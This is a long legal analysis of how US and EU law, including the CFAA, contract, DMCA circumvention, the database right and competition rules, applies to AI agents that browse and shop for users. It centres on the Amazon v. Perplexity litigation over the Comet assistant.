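The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, and obtained information from a protected computer, a category that covers practically every web server. They must also show that the defendant caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

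If an airline sued the maker of a booking agent, it could easily show that the agent obtained information, since any fare page contains some. It could count the time its staff spent investigating toward the loss. Two engineers who cost $100 an hour would reach $5,000 after 25 hours each. But the airline would need good evidence even for this sum. In January 2025 a judge overturned a jury's verdict for Ryanair against Booking.com because Ryanair hadn't proved $5,000 of loss.

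The airline would have more trouble with the other two elements, access and authorization. Courts interpret them cautiously because the same words define both the civil claim and the crime. If a judge reads them broadly to help an airline, prosecutors can use that reading too. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

### Trespass to computers

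Platforms can also bring an older claim, trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone else's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California applied it to a website. Bidder's Edge let people search several auction sites at once, and its software queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, which made up between 1% and 2% of eBay's traffic. eBay objected and blocked its network addresses, but Bidder's Edge continued through others. The judge ordered it to stop, and the people who wanted to compare auctions had no say. He reasoned that eBay's servers were private property, so eBay could set conditions for using them, and that other companies would add to the load if the court allowed this one to continue.

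California's highest court limited the trespass claim three years later in *Intel v. Hamidi*. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff, and Intel had told him to stop. The emails didn't damage or slow Intel's computers. The court ruled 4–3 that Intel had no trespass claim without such harm. It said the eBay case was different because it concerned the load on servers.

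Under *Hamidi*, a platform would struggle to sue over an agent that books one flight, because the agent loads roughly the pages its user would have loaded. But an agent that checks a fare every five minutes makes 8,640 checks in 30 days, while a person who looks twice a day makes 60. If 10,000 travelers used such agents, the airline would receive 2.9 million checks a day, about 29 times what Bidder's Edge sent to eBay. Modern servers can handle much more than eBay's could in 2000, but an airline could at least try to show harm.

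Most scraping plaintiffs also brought claims under the CFAA. In *Twenty Years of Web Scraping and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Sellars sorted 61 opinions into four rough phases. In the first decade, courts read the law broadly, and a site could win by pointing to almost any sign that the scraper was unwelcome. From the late 2000s they looked more for technical barriers, which helped scrapers. Then they read the law more broadly again, accepting that a site could revoke a particular visitor's permission. By 2018 some courts had begun to doubt that reading too. This history gives little reason to think the latest ruling has settled the law.

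### When the user says yes and the platform says no

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), from the third phase, is the precedent that most threatened personal agents. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. With its users' consent, it also used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched to other addresses.

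The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Power had broken the CFAA. Power could reasonably have thought at first that its users' consent was enough, but after the letter it needed Facebook's permission too. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw the visitor out, and the friend's key gives them no right to return. The court added that breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, so Power's liability depended on the letter.

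The Supreme Court narrowed another part of the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed into the database and his motive didn't change that. It described the test as whether the gates to a computer, or to part of one, are up or down. But it did not decide whether a contract or written policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

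A year later the Ninth Circuit applied this test to scraping in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ sued. The court upheld a preliminary injunction that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ while the case continued. Anyone with a browser could see the profiles, so there was no gate to close, and access "without authorization" probably didn't apply. LinkedIn later won on contract grounds.

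The court in *hiQ* kept the *Power Ventures* rule for data behind a login. Under the CFAA, an agent could therefore read an airline's public fares without the airline's permission, but if it signed in to change a booking, the airline could revoke its permission by sending its maker a letter. This was a problem for agents because many of their most useful tasks require an account.

BrandTotal paid volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the ads Facebook showed them, and it sold the results to advertisers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a federal district judge in California found that the 2021 version of the extension read only what Meta had already sent to the user's computer. As SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains, the judge concluded that this software was not itself accessing or communicating with Meta's servers. On that reasoning, BrandTotal did not need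 Meta's permission under anti-hacking law to collect data this way.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet's browser and assistant run on the customer's computer, while its AI models run on Perplexity's servers. If a customer asks for cheap batteries on Amazon, the models pick each action, such as clicking the third product, and the assistant carries it out in the browser. The assistant may send the servers relevant browsing history as well as screenshots, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

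Only the browser contacts Amazon, but Perplexity's servers determine much of what the browser does there. Both sides could therefore describe the system accurately and reach opposite conclusions. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

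### The suit and the injunction

Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. It also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). When these failed, it sued on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and California's counterpart. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's requests as ordinary browsing and endangering customers' data by sending private account information to Perplexity's servers (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*). Perplexity called this "litigious bullying" in a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), and argued that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising.

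Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. She followed *Power Ventures* because, although customers had let Comet into their accounts, Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. According to a summary on Mondaq, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data those agents had obtained. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold about a week later.

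Amazon defended the injunction in April, calling Comet "a textbook violation" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). At the June 11 hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying such an old law to AI (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

### Why the customer is the visitor

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The Supreme Court had explained "access" in *Van Buren* as entering a computer system or a part of one, and the panel found that Perplexity probably hadn't entered Amazon's. The panel didn't decide whether Amazon's objection outweighed its customers' consent.

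The panel reached this conclusion in two steps, as Wilson Sonsini explains. It first found that Perplexity's computers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, relying on the account in the EFF brief, which it called the clearest. It then concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers by using the assistant as its tool, because the customer was the one using it. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering.

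The assistant couldn't be the intruder either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the panel called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The dispute was still about who was using the tool, because a hacker who uses a password-guessing program is guilty even though the program isn't a person.

With Comet, the customer was the visitor because the customer asked for the purchase and the customer's computer sent the requests. If either fact changed, the panel's reasoning would be much weaker. The browser's location isn't enough by itself, since a banking Trojan may run on the victim's phone and contact the bank from there, but the thief is the one breaking in.

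The panel said *Power Ventures* didn't require a different result because the court in that case had mostly analyzed authorization and had not closely examined access. *BrandTotal* also differed somewhat from this case, since Comet's assistant clicks and buys while BrandTotal's extension only collected data. The panel also applied the rule of lenity. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, customers who asked it to shop there might be criminally liable for helping, and the panel doubted that Congress had intended this.

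Amazon had a stronger argument under California's law, which defines access more broadly than federal law does. The state definition includes causing input to a computer, and the law covers anyone who gains or causes unauthorized access. A server that picks each click arguably causes input to Amazon's computers. The panel reasoned that the customer was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access, and rejected the state claim for the same reason as the federal one. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because more than one person can cause the same click.

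Amazon also had little evidence that it would suffer the serious harm needed for an injunction. It argued that the assistant might not find customers the best product or price. The panel thought customers would blame the assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court. The panel had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win these two claims on the evidence so far. It had not decided whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 loss, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. It also left open tort claims (civil wrongs such as trespass)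 and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow the ruling.

### Who chooses the click

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity makes most of the choices. Someone who types "buy cheap batteries" doesn't pick which pages to open or which buttons to press. Perplexity's servers do that for every customer, and they continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Power Ventures also acted with its users' consent, and it lost to Facebook. If Power had put the same software in a browser extension, Facebook would have received much the same messages from the same accounts, so it seems odd that a company could escape liability by running its software on its users' computers.

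In its petition to the full court, Amazon said the ruling had weakened websites' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" that enter their secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a hijacked agent can do the same damage in a customer's account whether a court regards the customer or Perplexity as the visitor.

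The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, had opposed Amazon's theory in April in a joint brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They argued that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when, with the user's consent, it opens only what the user may see. That argument is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, where users' consent was no longer enough after Facebook sent its letter. It works only if the court also accepts, as the panel did, that the service isn't the one gaining access.

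The brief's objection to the cease-and-desist letter itself is stronger. If such a letter can make ordinary browsing a crime, the company that sends it is in effect writing criminal law. The brief cites Meta's threat of legal action against New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political ads Facebook showed them. It also cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had been canceled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit by X.

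EFF adds that websites could use the same power against password managers and screen readers. In 2020 Facebook invoked anti-hacking laws in a letter to the makers of Friendly Social Browser, which changed how Facebook looked to its users. EFF also argues that a retailer could use the CFAA to stop customers from comparing its prices with other shops'.

EFF has another objection that would limit Amazon's claim even if Perplexity were the visitor. Most of Amazon's pages are open to everyone, and under *hiQ* a public page requires no authorization. The ACLU notes that Amazon accepted that the CFAA doesn't cover public websites, but argued that it applied once a Comet user had logged in. EFF replied that a public page doesn't become private because the reader is logged in. That seems right for product pages, but it wouldn't help Perplexity with a customer's order history or the checkout, which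 require an account.

On balance, the groups make a good case against using the CFAA in this dispute. Amazon's theory would treat a careful agent and a reckless one alike, because liability would depend on Amazon's letter and not on what the agent did. Amazon's security concern should be addressed, but a rule about storing passwords or confirming purchases would do that more directly.

### Agents on remote servers and agents that work overnight

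Meta's Muse runs its browser on Meta's computers, so if Muse shops on Amazon, those computers send Amazon the requests. The first step of the panel's reasoning would then lead to the opposite conclusion. If Amazon sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, it could rely on *Power Ventures* for anything that requires a login. Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid connecting their own computers directly to a platform.

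Meta would still have the defense that its user, not Meta, visited the website. People can rent a computer in a data center and browse from it, and few would say that the company that owns the computer visited the websites. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), recalls the *Cablevision* case, about a recording service that ran on a cable company's machines. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button.

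Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that points the other way, in which Ticketmaster won against RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG supplied brokers with ticket-buying software and passed their requests through its own network addresses. Muse shares features with both cases. Each user gets a dedicated machine and starts the task, but Meta's model chooses the steps and Meta stores the passwords. Amazon would probably have the better argument, but it hasn't had to test that in court because it blocked Muse by technical means.

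The ruling therefore gives developers a legal reason to run agents on the customer's own computer, where websites have the hardest time detecting them. Running agents locally could also make customers' passwords safer, since the passwords can stay on the device.

An agent can run on the customer's computer and still act when the customer isn't there. Suppose a traveler tells one at bedtime to buy a particular ticket if the fare falls below $300, and it does so at 3 a.m. In a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the panel had described Comet's assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently" because it needed direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. The traveler is probably still the visitor, because the traveler gave the direction a few hours earlier and intended exactly this purchase, and the traveler's laptop sends the requests.

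A vaguer instruction makes responsibility harder to assign. If the traveler says only "keep my travel cheap", the agent might sign up overnight with a booking site the traveler has never heard of. The CFAA requires intentional access, and it is doubtful that the traveler intended to access that site. The agent is a tool and can't be responsible, so either its maker is or nobody is. A court reluctant to hold nobody responsible could find that the maker controlled the agent closely enough to have accessed the site itself, a possibility the panel expressly left open. The maker would be more exposed if its own servers controlled when the agent ran.

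The CFAA is easier to apply if someone hijacks the agent with a prompt injection. The attacker uses the agent to get into an account without permission, which neither the traveler nor the agent's maker intended. That is much closer to the break-ins Congress had in mind.

| Agent | Computer that contacts the site | Likely position under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's assistant, with the customer present | Customer's | The customer is the visitor, on the evidence so far |
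| Local agent carrying out a specific order overnight | Customer's | The customer is probably the visitor |
| Local agent that chooses its own sites and tasks | Customer's | Unclear; the maker may have enough control to be liable |
| Cloud agent in a customer's account, after a letter from the site | Maker's | The maker is at serious risk under *Power Ventures* |
| Cloud agent reading public pages without a login | Maker's | Probably no violation, under *hiQ* |

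### The customer's own legal risk

Even if the customer is the visitor, Amazon can still decide what that customer may do. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon remained free to regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users instead.

Such a claim would be difficult under *Van Buren*. The customer's password opens the account whether a person or a program uses it, so the gate is up under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test. But the Court left open whether a written rule can lower the gate, and a letter withdrawing one customer's permission would closely resemble the letter Facebook sent to Power. The panel's worry about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability would also weigh against Amazon.

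Amazon has little reason to sue a customer over a small purchase when it can close the customer's account. For most customers, losing the account is the more realistic danger, and the August ruling does not prevent it.

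## Contract, copyright and other claims against automated access

Closing an account stops only one customer's agent, so a platform that wants to block the agent everywhere needs a legal claim against the company that makes it. Contract law is the obvious replacement for anti-hacking law, but usually the customer, not the maker, has accepted the platform's terms. A copyright claim against the maker doesn't require a contract, but it is available only where the platform's barrier protects copyrighted material. Both kinds of claim are better suited to bulk scraping than to an agent doing a task for one person.

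### The terms that the August ruling left in force

The footnote in *Amazon v. Perplexity* lets Amazon regulate access "via private terms of service for its users", as Goldman quotes it in comments on McCarthy's post. But Perplexity may not be one of those users, because the panel treated the customer as the visitor, and it was the customer who agreed to Amazon's terms.

Those terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay within the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A customer who has Comet check out from their account therefore breaks the terms even if Comet identifies itself.

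Amazon originally cited the terms in support of its hacking claims. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21, eleven days after the full court refused to reconsider the ruling, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the dispute is about whether those servers contact Amazon directly, the hacking claims could also revive, because the August ruling depended on that question.

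### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim in California, a platform must show that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the defendant broke a term, and that the breach caused harm. LinkedIn used such a claim to defeat hiQ after losing on anti-hacking law. According to Ropes & Gray, the district court found in November 2022 that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The companies then settled through a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides accept. It awarded LinkedIn $500,000 and permanently barred hiQ from scraping the site.

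The same judge, Edward Chen, ruled for the scraper in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data sells scraped data and scraping tools. It had accepted Meta's terms by holding Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Chen held that the terms governed people's use of their accounts and did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. Meta dropped its remaining claim a month later.

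An agent that changes a traveler's booking has to log in, so it gains little from Bright Data's victory. An agent that only reads public fares is in a better position, because the airline must first show that the visitor accepted its terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that terms linked at the foot of a page did not bind a customer who had no real notice of them. But the user could lose that protection if the agent ticks "I agree". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

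The harm from one customer's breach is small. In the earlier example of a shop with advertising, each agent order cost the shop $3.50, so a customer who placed 100 orders would owe $350, which would barely cover an hour of a lawyer's time. If an agent company's customers placed a million orders, the harm would be $3.5 million, enough to justify a lawsuit. But to recover that from the company, the shop would first have to establish that the company is liable for its customers' breaches.

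The company may have accepted the terms itself, for example when its engineers opened accounts to test the agent. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), the judge found that RMG was subject to Ticketmaster's terms because it had used the site. She granted a preliminary injunction based on contract, copyright and circumvention, although Ticketmaster had not shown the loss that the CFAA requires. It is less clear that a maker's own promise covers orders its customers later place from their own accounts.

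A platform could instead accuse the agent's maker of inducing customers to break their contracts. It would have to show that the maker knew about the contract and intentionally caused a breach, and that the breach did harm. A warning letter helps prove that the maker knew. In its letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon told the company to stop "using, enabling, or deploying" Comet's agents in the store. Perplexity could answer that it offers a general browser and that its customers decide where to shop. That answer would be weaker if it had advertised shopping on Amazon after receiving the letter.

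This claim fits the August ruling better than any other, because a court could accept that the customer is the visitor and still hold Perplexity liable. But the court might award damages without ordering Comet to stay out. MediaPost quotes Judge Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". That objection would apply equally to an injunction based on contract.

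Heavier reliance on contract also puts ordinary people at risk. In McCarthy's post, Goldman warns that they could accidentally get into serious legal trouble unless they checked their permission to use every site they visit. An agent makes this worse because it may open twenty sites for one errand, and its user may never learn which ones.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

A platform can't always use its terms to stop people from copying what its users wrote. Federal copyright law displaces a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of material copyright covers and protects much the same right as copyright does, such as the right to control copying. The claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

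X sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts, but Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit in May 2024. He reasoned that X's users own the copyright in their posts and X has only a license, so enforcing X's contractual ban on copying would give it a power to exclude others that Congress gave to authors. It would also let X forbid copying that copyright law permits. Alsup found that X had not plausibly alleged harm to its servers, though he later let it pursue a narrower case about the strain on them.

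The judge in Reddit's suit against Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that sells Google search results, dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because both were really about copying, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The same objection could defeat part of Reddit's earlier suit against Anthropic, which alleged breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels and unfair competition (Reddit, 2025).

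This defense would do little for a shopping agent. Ordering batteries isn't copying, and Amazon's rule about who may place orders from an account doesn't protect the site's text or pictures. An agent that reads and summarizes restaurant reviews could use the defense more easily. Yelp may therefore find it harder than Amazon to enforce its terms against agents, even though Yelp has more to lose from agents that only read its site.

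### Getting past a CAPTCHA

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The plaintiff must show that the measure protects such a work, that the copyright owner authorized the measure, that the defendant bypassed it without permission, and that the plaintiff suffered an injury. The claim does not require the defendant to have agreed to any terms, so a plaintiff can sue an agent's maker directly.

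Two federal judges considered Google's SearchGuard in July 2026 and reached different results. SearchGuard uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to keep automated visitors off Google's search results pages, and SerpApi gets past it to collect the results it sells. On July 20, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi (PPC Land, *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*). She ruled that blocking scrapers from results that contain no copyrighted material did not count as protecting a copyrighted work. Google could revive only the part of its case about copyrighted images in its Knowledge Panels, the boxes of facts beside some results (Search Engine Journal, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*). It had until August 10 to do so and needed to show that the images' owners had authorized the barrier (Search Engine Roundtable,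 *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed*, 2026).

At the end of the month, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let most of Reddit's circumvention claims go ahead, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported. SearchGuard protects snippets of Reddit users' posts, though Reddit did not build it. Reddit's complaint also gave the details that Google's lacked. Loeb & Loeb explain that Reddit described an agreement requiring Google to protect the posts from unauthorized access, and that Reddit itself owns the copyright in tens of thousands of posts. Reddit still has to prove the claims.

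SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone may read by hand. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that recognizes residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else. The comparison suits a scraper better than a personal agent. An agent working for a traveler who may read a hotel's page is more like a machine that a resident sends home to fetch something. Whether the resident's permission extends to the machine depends on whose consent counts, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided in August.

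If the traveler solves the CAPTCHA and returns control to the agent, the hotel would have trouble showing that anyone bypassed it, because a person passed the test as intended. Letting the agent solve the CAPTCHA is riskier, and the risk may extend to the agent's maker, especially if the agent runs in the cloud. Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity itself had bypassed SearchGuard, partly because the company set the parameters and ran the queries. The maker of a cloud agent does both. The maker of a local agent may choose the steps, but the customer's computer sends the requests.

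The DMCA also forbids supplying tools designed or marketed for circumvention. Reddit alleges that SerpApi's product uses proxies and false user-agent strings to circumvent controls. A general shopping agent would be harder to describe as a circumvention tool, unless its maker advertised that it could defeat CAPTCHAs.

A robots.txt file gives a site no protection under this law because it is only a request that software stay away. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, reports that Judge Sidney Stein rejected a claim that OpenAI had circumvented such a file by crawling pages listed there as off-limits.

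When a circumvention claim succeeds, a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act, without proof of how much money the plaintiff lost. An agent that solved one CAPTCHA a month for each of 100,000 users would solve 1.2 million a year. If a court counted every one as a violation, the minimum award would be $240 million. At $3.50 an order, the contract harm from the same number of purchases would be $4.2 million. Agent companies therefore have a good legal reason to hand CAPTCHAs to their users, even when the AI model could solve them.

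### Ryanair's cases in Europe and Delaware

European law protects some collections of facts that American copyright law does not. The EU's database right covers a database whose maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. The maker can stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part, or from taking small parts so systematically that the effect is similar. Investment in creating the data doesn't count, so an airline that sets its own fares would find the right hard to use.

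In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), this weakness helped the airline. PR Aviation ran a Dutch comparison site that took fares from Ryanair's website and charged a commission on bookings. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that forbade commercial screen scraping. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protected Ryanair's data, the airline could restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. Owners of protected databases have less freedom, because EU law gives lawful users the right to take insubstantial parts and voids contract terms that take it away.

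National law may still limit such terms. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a booking site did not compete unfairly just by ignoring Ryanair's ban on screen scraping, but indicated that overcoming a technical barrier could change the result.

One user's search takes very little from a database. An airline with 1,000 routes on sale for 360 days has 360,000 combinations of route and date, and a traveler who compares three of them sees less than 0.001%. But if 100,000 users of one agent each checked three at random, together they would see about 57%. A court might attribute all of those searches to the agent's maker. In *Innoweb v. Wegener* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a search site infringed the database right by passing its visitors' queries to a database of car ads in real time, although each visitor saw only a few results. An agent that fetches a page for one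 user and keeps no copy is less like a rival search site, but the case shows that its maker can't rely on each search being small.

Ryanair also sued Booking.com in Delaware under the CFAA. In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had induced another company to enter parts of Ryanair's site without authorization, and put the loss at $5,000, the legal minimum. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025, but by then the case mattered less to either company's sales. Booking.com and several other agencies had stopped selling Ryanair flights in December 2023, which Ryanair said would leave slightly more of its seats empty that winter. In 2024 Ryanair signed agreements that let agencies including Kiwi.com and On the Beach sell its flights on terms it had approved.

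### Bulk scraping and one person's errand

Courts' objections to scraping don't all apply equally to personal agents. A scraper keeps and resells what it copies, while an agent usually needs a page only until its task is done. Loeb & Loeb note that in the SerpApi case, Judge Engelmayer gave weight to Reddit's deletion feature, which lets people take back posts about subjects such as addiction or fertility. A scraper's copy remains after the post is deleted, and an agent's copy might too if the agent's maker stores screenshots. A rule against agents keeping pages would therefore make the difference between them much clearer.

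The judge also accepted that Reddit might have lost profits, because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a license. A year or two ago, a platform could hardly have made this argument about a customer's agent, since it had no agent license to sell. Yelp now charges agents for access, so it could point to an unpaid fee. As more platforms sell access, it will be easier for them to prove what an uninvited agent cost them.

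Contract and copyright law also weren't designed to deal with mistaken purchases or hijacked agents, and winning damages for copied pages doesn't help a platform prevent either.

| Case | Main claim | Result | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) | Contract, copyright, circumvention | Preliminary injunction for Ticketmaster | The court barred RMG; other ticket bots continued |
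| *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) | Contract and database right | Ryanair may rely on its terms, subject to national law | Other agencies kept selling Ryanair flights |
| *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, on remand (2022) | Contract | $500,000 and a permanent injunction for LinkedIn | Closed to hiQ |
| *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) | Contract | Bright Data won | Logged-out scraping could continue |
| *X v. Bright Data* (2024) | Contract and trespass | Dismissed; a narrower case followed | Public posts stayed open to scraping, behind technical limits |
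| *Ryanair v. Booking* (2024–25) | CFAA | Judge overturned the verdict for Ryanair | Booking.com had already stopped selling the flights |
| *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025) | Circumvention of robots.txt | Judge rejected the claim | Obeying the file remained voluntary |
| *Google v. SerpApi* (2026) | Circumvention | Dismissed, with limited leave to amend | No order against SerpApi |
| *Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity* (2026) | Circumvention | Most of the circumvention claims proceed | No order to stop yet |
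| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2025–) | CFAA, then contract | Injunction thrown out; case continues | Comet may shop, but Amazon can close accounts |

Only hiQ got a court to order a platform to give its software access, but that order was temporary and hiQ's business collapsed before the case ended. The other scrapers and agents that won only defeated a particular claim. SerpApi can keep selling search results, as SerpApi (2026) promised on the day it beat Google, but Google can keep trying to detect it. A platform can also bring more of its visitors under its terms by limiting what people can read without an account, as X began doing in 2023.

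A platform that won in court usually shut out the defendant and few others. RMG and hiQ lost access, but neither injunction bound their competitors. A victory over Perplexity could have a wider effect because a handful of companies make the leading agents. A large company can't easily ignore a court order or reappear under another name, and it would have more reason than a small scraper to negotiate, as Ryanair's agencies did.

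## Regulators that can order platforms to open up

Courts have rarely made a platform admit software it didn't want, but competition regulators can order access as a remedy, set the terms and fine a company that disobeys. Between December 2025 and July 2026, regulators in Italy, Brazil and the European Union used these powers to make Meta and Google admit rival AI assistants. However, the powers apply only to the largest platforms, and most of the shops, airlines and banks where people would want to use an agent are too small to be covered.

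### How refusing access becomes an offense

A company can normally choose whom it deals with. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty limits that freedom for a company that dominates a market. A regulator first has to define the market and show that the company dominates it, using evidence such as how many users it has and how hard it is for them to switch. Then it has to show that the refusal harms competition. The company can offer a justification, such as security, and the regulator checks whether the reason is real and whether a milder measure would have been enough. If the justification fails, the regulator can order access. It then also has to set the terms of access, because a high enough price can still keep rivals out.

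Harm is usually the hardest part to prove. EU courts have traditionally asked whether access was indispensable to the rival. In 2025 the Court of Justice relaxed that test in a case about Google's refusal to allow an app for finding charging stations on Android Auto, its software for car screens. The relaxed test applies to platforms that a company built for others to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* argues that WhatsApp's interface for businesses is such a platform. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* says regulators can more easily condemn a company for withdrawing access than for refusing it the first time. It still predicts that the final decision on WhatsApp will depend partly on indispensability.

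These distinctions would help Amazon, which built its store for human shoppers and never agreed to admit Muse. Meta would probably have to prove that no agent could compete without access to Amazon, which is hard when other large shops have let Muse in. Dominant platforms' lawyers may also advise against opening an interface to agents, because the law may not let the platforms close it again.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids much of this argument. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates companies as "gatekeepers", mainly by size. The usual thresholds include 45 million monthly users in the EU and either €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue or a market value of €75 billion. Gatekeepers have a fixed list of duties, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that each breach harms competition. By spring 2026 it had designated seven companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking,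 ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Businesses use a WhatsApp API to answer their customers, and AI companies used it to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. On October 15, 2025, Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose AI assistants from the API starting January 15, 2026. The ban would remove ChatGPT, Luzia and Poke from WhatsApp but not Meta's own assistant, Meta AI.

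Italy's competition authority acted first because it was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. On November 25 it added the new terms to that case and gave Meta a week to argue against a temporary order. In late December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms.

In Brazil, the chatbot makers Luzia and Zapia complained to the competition authority, CADE, in November. On January 12, three days before Meta's terms were due to take effect, CADE ordered the company to suspend them. Dominance was easy to show, since CADE found that 99% of Brazilian smartphone owners had WhatsApp installed, according to PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move* (2026). Meta replied that chatbots could overload its systems. CADE's tribunal upheld the order on March 4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary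 injunction suspending Meta’s update*. A CADE document records that a federal court had granted Meta an injunction against the order but later revoked the injunction and found the order proportionate. In April, CADE kept a daily fine running until Meta proved that it had fully complied, according to the session's minutes, *Ata de Sessão de Julgamento* (2026).

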